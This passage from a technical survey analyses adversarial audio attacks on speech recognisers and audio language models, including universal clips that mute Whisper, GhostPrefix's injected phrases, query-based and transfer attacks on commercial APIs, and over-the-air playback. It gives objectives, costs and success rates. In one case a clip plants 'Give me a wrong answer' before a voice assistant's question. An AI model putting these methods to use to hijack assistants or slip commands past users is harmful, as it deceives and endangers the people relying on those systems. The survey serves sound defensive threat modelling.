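Raina, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Muting Whisper*, found a sound that makes Whisper transcribe nothing. Whisper's decoder writes a transcript piece by piece and stops when it produces a special end marker. The marker belongs to the model's vocabulary like any word, but nobody ever pronounces it. Raina and colleagues set out to find a sound for it. They looked for a 0.64-second clip a that maximises

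Π_j P(first output = end marker | a ⊕ x_j),

where ⊕ means that the clip comes directly before the recording x_j, and the product runs over all the training recordings. If the marker comes first, the decoder stops before it has written a word.

One short clip can do this because the attacker has to control only the first output, and the rest follows from it. Carlini and Wagner had to get every character right. The clip also consists of just 10,240 numbers, which Raina and colleagues fitted to 2,864 recordings, so it could not be tailored much to any one of them. Measurements of sensitivity support this explanation. The first output of the medium-sized Whisper was over 20 times as sensitive to the clip as to the speech when the attack worked, but more sensitive to the speech when it failed.

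The clips muted 97.8% to 99.7% of nearly 3,000 new recordings, depending on which of eight Whisper models was the target. A random clip of the same length did nothing. The recordings that weren't muted were mostly long, and their transcripts still lost at least two-fifths of their words. The same clips muted more than 92% of recordings from three other collections, including TED talks and BBC broadcasts. They were less reliable when the operator had set Whisper to translate into English. They still muted at least 94% of recordings on the smallest model, but only 11% to 51% on the medium one, depending on the language.

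When Raina and colleagues tested the clips on Whisper models of a different size, the success rate was 0% for every pair of models. They explain this by comparing how the models represent their vocabularies. Ordinary words such as "zoo" have similar neighbours in every model because they sound the same everywhere, but the end marker has no sound, so its neighbours differ from model to model. Even a clip trained on four English-only models together worked on only two of them.

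Wong and Shen (2025), in *Whisper Smarter, not Harder*, also found no transfer between two small Whisper models. They made the clip shorter and quieter. Of the simple defences they tested on the smallest model, a low-pass filter weakened the attack, but the mu-law compression used in telephony did not. Most of their results come from a single run, and they did not test an attacker who adapts to the filter.

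A clip can also change the model's task. A marker before Whisper's first output sets whether it transcribes or translates. According to *GhostPrefix* (Liu, Innuganti and Yan, 2026), Raina and Gales used a short sound in 2024 to make Whisper translate when the operator had asked for a transcript. Liu and colleagues say such attacks work because the opening audio has an unusually large influence on the decoder's first words, and each later word depends on those before it.

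In *Universal Acoustic Adversarial Attacks for Flexible Control of Speech-LLMs*, Ma, Qian and colleagues (2025) extended this to audio language models, which were harder to mute. On Qwen2-Audio, a 0.64-second clip had no muting effect, but a 1.6-second clip muted over 95% of recordings and a 3.2-second clip muted nearly all of them. On Granite-Speech, the 3.2-second clip worked 98.5% of the time when the decoder always took the most likely next piece of text. The rate fell to 46% when the decoder compared several candidate transcripts, because its default settings favoured longer ones. An attacker who has the weights may therefore still need to know which decoding settings the operator uses.

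The 3.2-second clip also worked with instructions that Ma and colleagues had not used to compute it. When Qwen2-Audio was asked to identify the speaker's gender instead of transcribing, it still gave no answer for 97% of the recordings. Another clip made the model transcribe speech in English when it was asked to translate it into French. The word error rate was 6.3%, close to the 5.2% for transcripts the model was asked to produce.

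They then made the muting selective. One clip silenced 92% of recordings of women and 15% of recordings of men. Another silenced 85% of English recordings and no French ones. An operator who uses only one voice or language to test for tampering could miss such an attack, and might mistake the silenced users for people whose speech the model recognizes poorly.

### Speech that has not been spoken yet

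In a live conversation, an attacker can't compute a perturbation for the next sentence because nobody has said it yet. A universal clip avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on what is said. *Hearing the Unspoken* (Xie, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a language model to predict what will be said next.

The Semantic Gambit attack first transcribes the opening few seconds of speech. Llama 3 8B, an openly released language model, then predicts up to 15 further pieces of text. A small generator network uses the audio heard so far, its transcript and the prediction to produce a perturbation for a three-second stretch of upcoming speech. The attacker needs the recogniser's weights to train this generator, because it learns from gradients that pass back through the recogniser. Once trained, the generator produces each perturbation in a single pass, and the whole process takes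 0.6 seconds on average.

The attack raised the word error rate of Wav2Vec 2.0, a recogniser that Meta released in 2020, from 2.05% to 35.63% at a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 dB. This was about three times the damage of the best earlier attack on live speech. Xie and colleagues trained the same generator without the text and found that the text accounted for up to 20 percentage points. The attack is untargeted, so it is better suited to keeping one's own conversation out of someone else's transcripts than to planting a command.

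With no delay between listening and playing, Semantic Gambit beat a standard iterative attack that had the complete recording and the correct transcript. The standard attack must not have found the best perturbation, because an attacker with the whole recording could always have used the same one as Semantic Gambit. Xie and colleagues also scaled each perturbation to the loudness of the speech it was going to cover, which a live attacker would have to guess.

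GhostPrefix, the attack by Liu and colleagues, returns to the universal clip but lets the attacker choose the text. For a clip a, it minimises

the average over many recordings x of L(f(a ⊕ x), y(x)), with ‖a‖ ≤ ε,

where L is the loss and y(x) is the output the attacker wants for that recording. There are three versions:

| Version | Desired output | Digital result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompted | The attacker's phrase, followed by the normal transcript | 97.6% success on average across 13 models |
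| Targeted | One fixed sentence, whatever the user says | 94.4% on average across 8 models |
| Untargeted | Anything wrong | Average word error rate of 118% |

The 94.4% is the average of the per-model results, although Liu and colleagues give 93.4% in their text. Success ranged from 84% on Whisper large-v3 to nearly 100% on Whisper small. The fixed sentence can replace a much longer utterance because the clip makes the decoder write it and then stop, as in the muting attack. In the prompted version, the user's words stay mostly intact. The rest of the transcript differed from the normal one by about 8% on average and about 20% on the largest Whisper models.

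Liu and colleagues used an audio clip to push the output of the model's encoder as far as possible from what it would be without the clip, rather than trying to control the transcript. On Whisper large-v3, this raised the word error rate to 103%, compared with 16% when they tried to make the normal transcript unlikely. The rate can exceed 100% because inserted words count as errors.

A perturbation computed for one recording has to line up with the speech to within one audio sample. GhostPrefix, like the clips that mute Whisper, does not need such exact synchronisation, but it has to play before the words it is meant to affect. In tests with five people speaking freely to a laptop, the researchers played it at the start of speech or in natural pauses.

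They also made the clips resemble a phone notification or a car horn and optimized them to survive playback. Over the air, the prompted version succeeded 91.5% of the time and the targeted one 89.5%. Indoors, the loudspeaker was only 20 cm from the laptop for the prompted version and 10 cm for the targeted one. An attacker that close could play a spoken command instead, so GhostPrefix's advantage is that bystanders hear an odd chime rather than words. Twenty listeners rated real everyday sounds 4.1 out of 5 for naturalness and the clips between 2.4 and 2.9, even though the researchers had told them all the sounds were normal recordings.

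In one of two demonstrations, the altered text put "Give me a wrong answer" before a question about the US capital, and an open-source voice assistant replied with Albuquerque. In the other, a note-taking tool recorded that next week's meeting had been cancelled. Zoom, which was transcribing the same conversation during the first test, did not transcribe the added phrase. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that the clip is hard to notice. It is also evidence that the clip affects one recogniser and not another, so an operator who compared the two transcripts would have seen the attack.

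### How hard it is to get the weights

Attackers can get white-box access to the models in this section by downloading them. Whisper's code and weights are free under a permissive licence, and the 13 recognisers that Liu and colleagues attacked are all public. Both products in their demonstrations run Whisper. Commercial devices can contain open components too. Schönherr and colleagues partly reverse engineered the software of an Amazon Echo in 2018 and concluded that it used Kaldi, an open toolkit. Having the toolkit doesn't give an attacker the weights that a company has trained with it.

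Computing power is not much of an obstacle either. Raina and colleagues made each muting clip in 0.45 to 8.4 hours on one data-centre graphics card. Clips for all eight models would take about 25 hours, or $50 at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. Using the finished clips requires no expertise and no further computing.

The attacker still has to find out exactly which model the target uses, including its size, because a clip made for one size of Whisper does nothing to another. The code or settings menu of open-source software may show this. A hosted service may never disclose its model, and may change it without notice. Fine-tuning also makes the attack harder. The experiments on Whisper and Qwen2-Audio used the public versions, and a company that trains its copy further ends up with different weights. The attack then works only if it transfers from the public model to the fine-tuned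 one.

If a product runs a released model unchanged, its threat model should assume that any outsider can obtain the weights. The profile below treats a perturbation made for one recording separately from a universal clip, because besides the weights, the attacker needs different things for each.

| Question | Perturbation made for one recording | Universal clip before the speech |
| --- | --- | --- |
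| What does the attacker want? | Chosen text, any error or silence | Silence, added or replaced text, a different task or any error |
| Who is the attacker? | Whoever supplies or can edit the recording | The speaker, or a third party who can get a sound in before the speech |
| Where does the sound enter? | A file or stream that reaches the model nearly unaltered | A file or stream, or the air at close range |
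| What does the attacker know? | The model from preprocessing to decoding, and the full recording in advance | The exact version of the model and preferably its decoding settings, but nothing about the speech |
| How many attempts are possible? | Unlimited rehearsals on a private copy, with full scores and gradients; one live attempt may be enough | The same, and the clip can be reused on other people |
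| Who must not notice? | Anyone who plays the file, or nobody if only a machine opens it | People who hear half a second to three seconds of noise or an odd chime, and anyone who checks the transcript |
| What does it cost? | From under two minutes to about an hour of computing per recording in 2018 | About half an hour to eight hours of computing, once per Whisper model, and a loudspeaker for use through the air |

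## Attackers who have only an API or a similar public model

An attacker who can't get a model's weights may still buy access to the model. Google, Microsoft, Alibaba and other companies sell speech recognition through an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's software send a recording and receive the text. Anyone with an account can test sounds on the real target. An attacker who wants to send fewer queries can develop the attack on a public model that resembles the target, or alter a command in ways that most recognisers' feature extraction ignores.

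### What a public API gives an attacker

An API provider decides what a query costs, how many queries each customer may send, what each query returns and which accounts to close. In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Commercial Speech Platforms with Minimal Information*, Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2021) attacked eight services that recognise speech or speakers. The services from Google and Microsoft returned a confidence score with each result, while those from Alibaba, Tencent, iFlytek and Jingdong returned only the result.

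If a company builds its telephone agent on a commercial API, any outsider can test attacks on the same recogniser from their own account, where the company can't see them. Some voice assistants, such as Siri, are harder to test attacks on because they have no API that software can query.

Some APIs run models whose weights are public. Fang, Wang and colleagues (2024) note in *Zero-Query Adversarial Attack on Black-box Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* that OpenAI's transcription API ran Whisper large-v2 at the time. An attacker could have downloaded the weights and computed gradients without querying the API.

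### Searching with scores

Without weights, an attacker can't calculate how each audio sample affects the output, but scores make it possible to measure the effect. Take the invented recogniser from the previous section, which hears recordings of two samples and knows only "lock" and "open". The attacker doesn't know its formula and sends three slightly different recordings:

| Recording | P("open") | Change |
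| --- | --- | --- |
| (0.10, 0.30) | 37.8% | |
| (0.11, 0.30) | 38.7% | +0.9 points |
| (0.10, 0.31) | 37.1% | −0.7 points |

The first sample should go up and the second down, in a ratio of about 4 to 3. This is the direction the weights would have given. But a one-second recording often has 16,000 samples, so testing them one by one would take 16,001 queries for a single small step.

Attackers therefore change many samples at once. Alzantot, Balaji and Srivastava (2018), in *Did you hear that?*, used a genetic algorithm against a small network that classifies one-second recordings as single words, such as "yes", "no" and "stop". The algorithm makes many copies of a recording, adds faint random noise to each, and queries the network for the probability of the target word in each copy. It then makes a new generation by mixing samples from the copies, favoring those with higher probabilities,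 and adding a few random changes. It repeats this until the target word is the network's top prediction, or stops after 500 rounds.

The attack succeeded in 87% of 4,500 cases, with a median time of 37 seconds. The noise stayed below 1% of the maximum amplitude, and 23 listeners still heard the original word 89% of the time. The paper gives no query count, but each round takes one query per copy, so a population of 20 would use up to 10,000 queries over 500 rounds.

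Making a system transcribe a chosen sentence is much harder than changing its choice between a few words. Taori and colleagues combined a genetic algorithm with gradient estimation to attack DeepSpeech. According to Zheng and colleagues, the attack used about 300,000 queries per recording and produced the target only 35% of the time. It also needed scores from the network's last layer, which commercial services don't return. Devil's Whisper, a 2020 attack, needed only about 1,500 queries because it used a commercial service's confidence scores to help build a surrogate model.

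### Searching with only the final text

Hiding the scores is an obvious response, since ordinary customers rarely need them. Occam, the main attack by Zheng and colleagues, does without the scores by starting from a success. For an original recording x and a target command t, it looks for the sound x′ that minimises

D(x′, x) if the service transcribes x′ as t, and infinity otherwise,

where D measures the distance between the two sounds. The search starts with synthetic speech of the command itself, which the service already transcribes correctly. Occam then blends in more and more of the original recording, a song for example, until the transcript is about to change. It can find this point quickly by halving the remaining range with each query, so that ten queries locate it to within a thousandth.

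From there, Occam makes small random changes, keeping each one only if the result is closer to the original and the service still returns the command. The algorithm also learns which kinds of change have worked and tries more of them. A recording can have nearly 100,000 samples, so Occam divides them into groups and improves one group at a time.

Occam produced all ten target commands on each of five commercial services, using 30,000 queries per recording, or 10,000 on Google's service. This perfect score means little, because the search starts from a sound that already produces the command and accepts only changes that still produce it. Five other text-only methods also produced all ten commands on all five services.

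The signal-to-noise ratio is more informative. Occam's averaged 14.4 dB, which means the original audio had about five times the amplitude of the change. The other five methods averaged between 6.2 and 8.5 dB. Occam did best on Alibaba's service, at 17.8 dB, and worst on Microsoft's, at 10.7 dB.

Even so, people can often hear the command. When Fang and colleagues played Occam recordings to 38 people through laptop speakers, the listeners noticed speech 79% of the time and recognised the command 29% of the time on first hearing. With headphones, they recognised it 49% of the time. Someone paying attention would probably notice an Occam recording, though someone busy with something else might not.

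The same method made three speaker recognition services from Microsoft and Jingdong identify the wrong person, with 10,000 queries per target. Here the search starts from a recording of the victim. An attacker with that recording could also play it unaltered, so Occam helps mainly when someone nearby might recognise the voice.

FakeBob, an older attack that relied on scores, worked in only 2 of 600 attempts on these three services. Zheng and colleagues suspect that Microsoft had updated its system since FakeBob came out. An update can stop an attack even if the provider doesn't know the attack exists.

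### Changing the melody of speech

*SMACK* (Yu, Chang and colleagues, 2023) changes a speaker's prosody, meaning the pitch, rhythm and stress, instead of adding noise. People say the same sentence differently when they are angry or sad, and listeners still understand it, but a recogniser may not.

SMACK uses a generative speech model to produce new versions of a recording, with the prosody set by a list of numbers. A genetic algorithm searches for numbers that produce the target transcript, and gradient estimation then refines them. Longer sentences need longer lists, so the algorithm can also insert and delete entries.

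SMACK's attack on speech recognisers needs only the transcript, which it grades by how close the words sound to the target. If the target is "open", a transcript of "oven" is closer than one of "lock".

SMACK's average success rate was 84.9% on five speech recognisers and 99.2% on two speaker recognition systems. Three of the seven systems were commercial products. Unlike Occam, SMACK doesn't need a recording of the victim to attack speaker recognition, but it needs confidence scores. Most of the 168 people in a listening study found its audio more natural than audio from two noise-based attacks.

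A signal-to-noise ratio can't measure how noticeable such a change is. Shifting a word by a few milliseconds alters almost every sample in it, yet the sentence sounds much the same. A filter that removes faint noise doesn't help either, because the change adds none.

### What the queries cost

Transcription services commonly charge by the length of the audio, so the bill for an attack is

number of queries × minutes per query × price per minute.

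At an assumed price of 1.2 cents per minute, a five-second recording costs a tenth of a cent. The last column assumes one query per second.

| Attack | Queries | Cost | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Devil's Whisper | About 1,500 | $1.50 | 25 minutes |
| Occam, speaker recognition | 10,000 | $10 | 2.8 hours |
| Occam, chosen text | 30,000 | $30 | 8.3 hours |
| Taori and colleagues, if a service returned the scores | About 300,000 | $300 | 3.5 days |

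If the provider rounded every request up to 15 seconds, the Occam attack on a speech recogniser would cost $90. Without rounding, but at ten times the assumed price, it would cost only $300, and honest customers would also pay ten times as much for everything they transcribe. Raising prices is therefore a poor defence against attackers who expect to gain more than a few hundred dollars.

Rate limits help more, because at 1,000 queries a day Occam would need a month to make one recording, although an attacker could spread the queries over several accounts. Fang and colleagues also think that so many near-identical queries are easy to detect, but only the API provider can look for them. A company that uses the API will see nothing until the finished recording arrives.

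### Why perturbations rarely transferred

An attacker can avoid the provider's controls by computing the perturbation on a surrogate model. For images, a perturbation made for one network often fools another. To test whether this also happens for speech, Abdullah and colleagues trained several copies of DeepSpeech for their 2020 survey. The copies had the same design, training data and settings, and differed only in the random numbers that training started from.

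The researchers then used Carlini and Wagner's method to make 17,243 altered recordings that produced a chosen sentence on one copy. None produced that sentence on another copy, and it wasn't among that copy's ten most likely transcripts. Attacks still failed on the second copy when both copies started from the same random numbers. All 239,968 recordings made with a different attack method also failed on the other copy.

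Abdullah and colleagues blame the graphics cards used for training, which introduce small random differences into the calculations. Over a long training run, these differences lead to models that are equally accurate but have different boundaries between transcripts.

The invented recogniser computed the score z = 4x₁ − 3x₂ and wrote "open" whenever z was above zero. Suppose a second recogniser uses z = x₁ − 2x₂. Both give the original recording a score of −0.5. The perturbation from the previous section, (0.092, −0.069), raises the first score to 0.07, so the first recogniser writes "open". It raises the second score only to −0.27, so the second still writes "lock". Multiplying the perturbation by 2.2 would make both write "open".

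In the survey's experiments, louder perturbations transferred better only when the target was very close to the original. For "Mary had a little lamb", such a target might be "Mary belittled a lamb". When the target was the model's second-ranked transcription, 6.5% of the quieter recordings and 40% of the louder ones transferred. For the third-ranked transcription, the figures were 3% and 31%.

The survey mentions one success with real commands, CommanderSong, which hid them in music. The attack transferred from the open toolkit Kaldi to iFlytek's commercial service but not to DeepSpeech. Abdullah and colleagues think iFlytek had probably fine-tuned a Kaldi model, which would leave most of its decision boundaries unchanged. A company therefore shouldn't assume that fine-tuning a public model protects it from transferred attacks.

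### Starting from a quiet command

Four years later, Fang and colleagues reported that their ZQ-Attack transferred every command to every service they tried, without querying the services while making the recordings. The attack uses four small public recognisers as surrogates. Two are convolutional networks, which are good at detecting short local patterns, and two are transformers, which relate distant parts of a recording.

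The attack begins with synthetic speech of the command and a song to hide it in. It searches for the place in the song where the command can be quietest while all four surrogates still transcribe it. It then refines the added sound δ by minimising, for each surrogate f,

ℓ(f(x + δ), t) + c₁ · ‖δ/x‖ + c₂ · ‖M(x + δ) − M(x_t)‖, with |δᵢ| ≤ ε|xᵢ| for every sample i.

Here x is the song, t the target text and x_t the spoken command. The first term is the usual loss. The second keeps the change small relative to the song, and the limit on δ allows a larger change where the song is loud. The third term pulls the classic speech features, M, of the whole mixture towards those of the spoken command.

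ZQ-Attack goes through the surrogates in a new random order each round. At each surrogate, it also uses the versions of δ just produced with the earlier ones, so the result doesn't fit one model while working worse on the others. It keeps only recordings that work on all four surrogates. One run takes about ten minutes on a gaming graphics card.

All ten commands worked on the services of Microsoft, Tencent, Alibaba and OpenAI, at an average of 21.9 dB. Another 20 commands worked on all four. Listeners using laptop speakers recognised 3% of the commands on first hearing, compared with 29% of Occam's. With headphones, they recognised 15%.

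A single surrogate already gave an average success rate of 81%, two gave 99% and four gave 100%, so the ensemble is probably not the main reason for this success. Carlini and Wagner's method failed every time Fang and colleagues tried it on the same services. Unlike that method, ZQ-Attack starts with real speech of the command, which any good recogniser can pick out. The extra surrogates made the command harder to hear, improving the signal-to-noise ratio by about 5 dB.

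If this explanation is right, better recognisers should respond to quieter commands. This held within the Whisper family, where successful perturbations averaged 17.9 dB on the base model and 23.7 dB on the large one. Progress in speech recognition may therefore make this kind of attack easier.

The 100% figure means only that at least one of the recordings made for each command worked. An attacker who sends no queries can't know which one that is. In a test on Siri and Alexa, the researchers made ten recordings per command and played each up to three times. On average, 6.6 of the ten worked. An attacker with one recording and one chance to play it would therefore succeed at most about two times in three.

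Transfer also weakens a defence that compares the transcripts of different recognisers and raises an alarm if they differ. This defence would have caught GhostPrefix, the universal clip that altered one recogniser's transcript but not Zoom's. Fang and colleagues tested a version with up to four recognisers, and it missed all ten commands because the recognisers agreed on the wrong text.

### Causing errors on unfamiliar models

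An attacker who only wants a wrong transcript doesn't need to hide a command. Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, changed a learned description of the speech instead of the waveform. An encoder E turns the recording into features that capture its sounds, and a vocoder V, a network that generates audio, turns the features back into speech:

x′ = V(E(x) + δ), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ‖E(x)‖.

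They used Whisper small as the surrogate and looked for the change δ that made the correct transcript least likely. They expected such changes to transfer better than changes to individual audio samples, because different recognisers rely on similar speech sounds.

The attack raised Whisper small's word error rate from 4.8% to 75%. On models the attack had not used, the rate reached 53% for Whisper large and about 40% for HuBERT and Wav2Vec 2.0, two recognisers of a different design. The vocoder alone caused little of the increase, since the rate on Whisper small was only 6.6% when the researchers switched off the part of the objective that causes errors. They tested no commercial services.

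Sun, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *DUAP*, attacked commercial recognisers by adding one universal perturbation to every recording. The perturbation is meant to spoil the transcript and also make a speaker recognition system identify the speaker as a chosen person. The gradients for speech and speaker recognition turned out to be almost perpendicular, so a step towards one goal barely affects the other.

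DUAP succeeded on 84.0% of recordings on Tencent's service, 84.2% on Alibaba's and 60.0% on iFlytek's. An attack counted as successful if at least half the characters in the transcript were wrong. The average signal-to-noise ratio was −7 dB, so the perturbation had more than twice the amplitude of the speech. That is easy to hear, although Sun and colleagues describe the perturbation as hard to perceive. They compared DUAP with four other attacks but not with ordinary noise at the same volume, which would also cause many errors.

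DUAP is better suited to disrupting a service, or to making a recording look like someone else's, than to getting past a voice lock. The DUAP paper presents the attack as a threat to systems that check both the words and the speaker before carrying out a command, but a garbled transcript gives such a system no command to carry out. The speaker tests were also easier to beat than a real login, because the system had to pick the closest of 81 enrolled people and could not reject a voice. None of the speaker models was commercial.

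The table compares results on commercial speech recognition services. The figures for Devil's Whisper come from a rerun by Zheng and colleagues, and Occam's result on OpenAI's service comes from Fang and colleagues.

| | Devil's Whisper | Occam | ZQ-Attack | DUAP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aim | Chosen text | Chosen text | Chosen text | Half the characters wrong |
| Queries | About 1,500 | 30,000 (Google: 10,000) | 0 | 0 |
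| Microsoft | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | Not tested |
| Google | 5 of 10 | 10 of 10 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Tencent | 4 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 84.0% |
| Alibaba | 3 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 84.2% |
| iFlytek | 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 | Not tested | 60.0% |
| OpenAI | Not tested | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | Not tested |
| Average signal-to-noise ratio | 9.2 dB | 14.4 dB | 21.9 dB | −7.0 dB |

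### Mangling a command but keeping its features

Some attacks require only a good guess about how the target extracts features from audio, without a surrogate model or many queries. In *Practical Hidden Voice Attacks against Speech and Speaker Recognition Systems*, Abdullah, Garcia and colleagues (2019) made recordings of ordinary commands unintelligible to people while preserving the features a recogniser extracts.

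One method changes the phase, which classic features discard. The Fourier transform gives two numbers for each frequency, a and b, and the features keep only the magnitude √(a² + b²). The pairs (3, 4) and (5, 0) both have a magnitude of 5, so an attacker can replace one with the other without changing the features, although the speech sounds rough.

Reversing very short stretches of the recording has a similar effect. It leaves the magnitudes of each stretch's frequencies unchanged but creates jumps where the stretches meet, which people hear as noise. The researchers could also add loud high-pitched tones, which the recogniser's low-pass filter removes, or speed up the command until people could no longer follow it.

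The attacker makes several versions in this way, each in a fraction of a second, and sends them to the target. The attacker uses these queries only to find the most distorted version that the recogniser still accepts. The 2020 survey lists ten queries for this attack, compared with 30,000 for Occam.

The attack worked on all 12 systems the researchers tried. Seven were proprietary, including services from Google, IBM and Microsoft. Two Microsoft services that identify speakers still recognised the original speaker in the mangled audio, so an attacker would need a recording of someone to impersonate them. When the researchers played four commands through a loudspeaker about 30 cm from a microphone, all four worked on the Google and Bing services, three on each of the Houndify and IBM services, and two on Wit.ai's.

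One open recogniser, a version of Kaldi, at first rejected every mangled command played over the air. Abdullah and colleagues suspect that its training data contained too little noisy speech. Training a recogniser to cope with noise may therefore make it easier to attack. Similarly, the larger Whisper models in ZQ-Attack recognised quieter commands.

These services have changed since 2019, so the success rates are out of date. But many recognisers still discard phase, and training them differently doesn't restore it. The attack's main weakness is that people in the room hear a burst of harsh noise, and the attacker has to hope they don't connect it with what the device does next.

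### Hiding speech from transcription services

People can use the same methods to keep their own conversations out of a company's transcripts. To do this, they need audio that listeners can understand but speech recognisers can't. *Whispering Under the Eaves* (2025), which shares three authors with DUAP (Jin, Cao and Hao), is about protecting users' privacy from commercial speech recognisers.

DUAP fails the first half of that test because it drowns out the speech. The method of Liao and colleagues comes closer. Ten volunteers transcribed its output with an error rate of 5.5%, while Whisper small had an error rate of 75%. The method takes about ten seconds per utterance on a data-centre graphics card, which is fine for a voice message but too slow for a phone call.

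Keeping speech from being transcribed is harder in one respect than planting a command, because every recogniser must fail every time, while an attacker may need only one success. A transcript with an error rate of 40% to 50% can still contain names and keywords. The company can also keep the recording and transcribe it again years later with a better model.

An operator can't tell from the audio alone why someone altered it. A customer who doesn't want a bank to transcribe a call and a fraudster who wants to avoid the bank's keyword alerts might use the same software. If a safety check depends on the transcript, the threat model should cover both.

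### The profile

| Question | Queries to the target | Transfer from public models | Signal processing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What does the attacker want? | Chosen text or a false identity | Chosen text or any error | A command that people can't understand, or a false identity |
| Who is the attacker? | Anyone with an account | Anyone who can run public models, including speakers protecting their privacy | Anyone with a recording of the command, or of the victim's voice |
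| Where does the sound enter? | Mostly as a file | As a file, or through the air at close range | As a file, or through the air at close range |
| What does the attacker know? | The task, and which service the target uses | The task, and public models that resemble the target | The task, and roughly how the target extracts features |
| How many attempts are possible? | Thousands of rehearsals, with scores or only text in return | Unlimited rehearsals on surrogates; several live attempts improve the odds | About ten rehearsals |
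| Who must not notice? | The API provider during rehearsal, then anyone who hears the recording | Anyone who hears the recording | People hear the noise but must not suspect a command |
| What does it cost? | For Occam, about $10 to $30 and 3 to 8 hours at the assumed price and speed | Seconds to minutes of computing per recording | Minutes, and almost no money |

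## Playing the attack through rooms, phones and calls

A perturbation that works when sent to the recogniser as a file often fails when played aloud. Carlini and Wagner's attack produced every target transcript from files but none over the air. Playback changes nearly every audio sample, so the attacker's tiny adjustments no longer reach the recogniser exactly as computed. Phone and internet calls distort the sound in other ways.

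### What a room does to a sound

Loudspeakers and microphones respond more strongly to some frequencies than to others, and small loudspeakers barely reproduce low ones. Parts of the perturbation therefore arrive too loud, too quiet or not at all. At a greater distance, the sound is weaker relative to the background noise, which can mask the smallest changes. The attacker also can't know where in the audio the recogniser's first frame will begin.

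Echoes cause more complicated damage. The room impulse response h is what a microphone would record if the loudspeaker played one very short click: the direct sound, followed by weaker and weaker echoes. A longer sound x is in effect a rapid series of clicks of different strengths, each with its own echoes. The microphone records their sum, the convolution of x and h:

y(n) = Σ_m x(m) · h(n − m).

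Suppose the invented two-word recogniser from the previous sections listens in a room with h = (1, 0.5), where every sample returns one step later at half strength. The altered recording was (0.192, 0.231). The microphone picks up 0.192 and then 0.231 + 0.5 · 0.192 = 0.327. The score, 4x₁ − 3x₂, drops from 0.07 to −0.21, and the recogniser writes "lock" instead of "open". A different perturbation works with or without the echo:

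| Perturbation | Score without echo | Score with echo |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | −0.50 | −0.65 |
| (0.092, −0.069) | 0.07 | −0.21 |
| (0.12, −0.13) | 0.37 | 0.04 |

The third one is about one and a half times as large as the second. Attacks on real recognisers also have to be louder to still work when played in a room.

### Computing one sound for many rooms

An attacker can rarely measure the exact impulse response, which changes when someone moves a chair or the device. The usual remedy is to look for a perturbation that works in many rooms at once, by minimising

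the average over many rooms h of ℓ((x + δ) ∗ h, t),

where ∗ stands for convolution, ℓ is the loss and t is the target text. The idea comes from research on images, where it produced a 3D-printed turtle that an image classifier took for a rifle from almost every angle.

In an early attack, *CommanderSong*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2018) used random noise instead of simulated rooms. They added the noise while computing their songs so that the hidden commands would still work with different loudspeakers and microphones. They played the songs 1.5 metres from an iPhone and passed its recordings to Kaldi. Depending on the command and the loudspeaker, Kaldi got 60% to 96% of the command's words right.

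Those figures are success rates for single words, not whole commands. One command had twelve words, most of them digits of a phone number. If errors were independent, a rate of 96% per word would give that command a 61% chance of being recognized in full, and a rate of 60% would give it almost no chance. The signal-to-noise ratio was below 2 dB, compared with 14 to 19 dB for songs sent as files, so the perturbation had about four-fifths of the song's amplitude. Two-thirds of listeners noticed something abnormal, but none made out any of the command.

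Two years later, Schönherr, Eisenhofer and colleagues (2020), in *IMPERIO*, used simulated rooms of random size, echo and layout to attack Kaldi. The attack needs the recogniser's weights but no access to the real room. The researchers made 20 recordings for each test and played each one five times, with the loudspeaker about three metres from the microphone. They counted how many produced exactly the target text:

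| | Short echoes simulated | Long echoes simulated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Room where echoes fade in 0.42 seconds | 5 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| 0.51 seconds | 1 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| 0.65 seconds | 0 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Average signal-to-noise ratio | 7.6 dB | 3.2 dB |
| Computing time for ten seconds of audio | 80 minutes | About 5 hours |

"Fade" here means a drop of 60 dB. Simulating longer echoes made the attack less sensitive to the room, but took four times as long and made the perturbation louder. Hiding the perturbation under the original sound reduced the noise by 2 to 4 dB, but the attack then never succeeded with short echoes and succeeded twice with long ones.

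The attack also worked in three ordinary rooms, though only for one or two recordings out of 20. One recording worked when played from outside an office through the open door, so an attacker may not need to enter the room. Errors generally increased as the researchers moved the loudspeaker from one to six metres away, but without masking, errors fell again at the longer distances. A threat model therefore can't include a fixed safe distance.

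Adapting the attack to the room brought no clear benefit. Across speech, music and birdsong, the adapted and generic versions each produced six complete successes out of 60. The generic version had lower word error rates, and Schönherr, Eisenhofer and colleagues say it clearly outperformed the adapted one.

These success rates are low for an attacker with one recording and one chance, but an attacker with the weights can make many recordings, test them in a similar room and keep the best.

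### More recent tests

Protopopov (2026), in *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network*, used over 700 simulated rooms at once. The calculation also imitated the limited frequency range of loudspeakers and microphones, shifted the recording randomly in time and applied masking. Protopopov left out one element at a time and played each resulting recording ten times from a portable speaker to a laptop:

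| Version | Exact target text | Word error rate | Computing time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everything included | 4 of 10 | 9% | 11.5 hours |
| No loudspeaker or microphone response | 2 of 10 | 20% | 8.2 hours |
| No time shifts | 1 of 10 | 24% | 5.0 hours |
| No simulated rooms | 0 of 10 | 87% | 1.1 hours |
| No masking | 0 of 10 | 44% | 1.0 hour |

The simulated rooms made the biggest difference. Protopopov concludes that masking makes the attack more robust, which is surprising because masking should weaken the perturbation. The extra computing time is a more likely explanation. The program increased the masking only after the attack had worked in every simulated room, so the masked version had over eleven times as long to improve. Masking also reduced the number of successes in most of the Imperio tests. Even the masked version sounded like noise on the recording.

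Several attacks with higher success rates were tested with the loudspeaker very close to the device. ZQ-Attack produced all ten commands on Siri and Alexa, but Fang and colleagues placed the loudspeaker about 10 cm away in a quiet office. The attack's signal-to-noise ratio was 15.8 dB, compared with 21.9 dB for files, so the perturbation was about twice as large relative to the song. The commands didn't include a wake word, which an attacker would have to supply separately. The loudspeaker was also within 20 cm in GhostPrefix's indoor tests. Anyone nearby might see a loudspeaker at that range.

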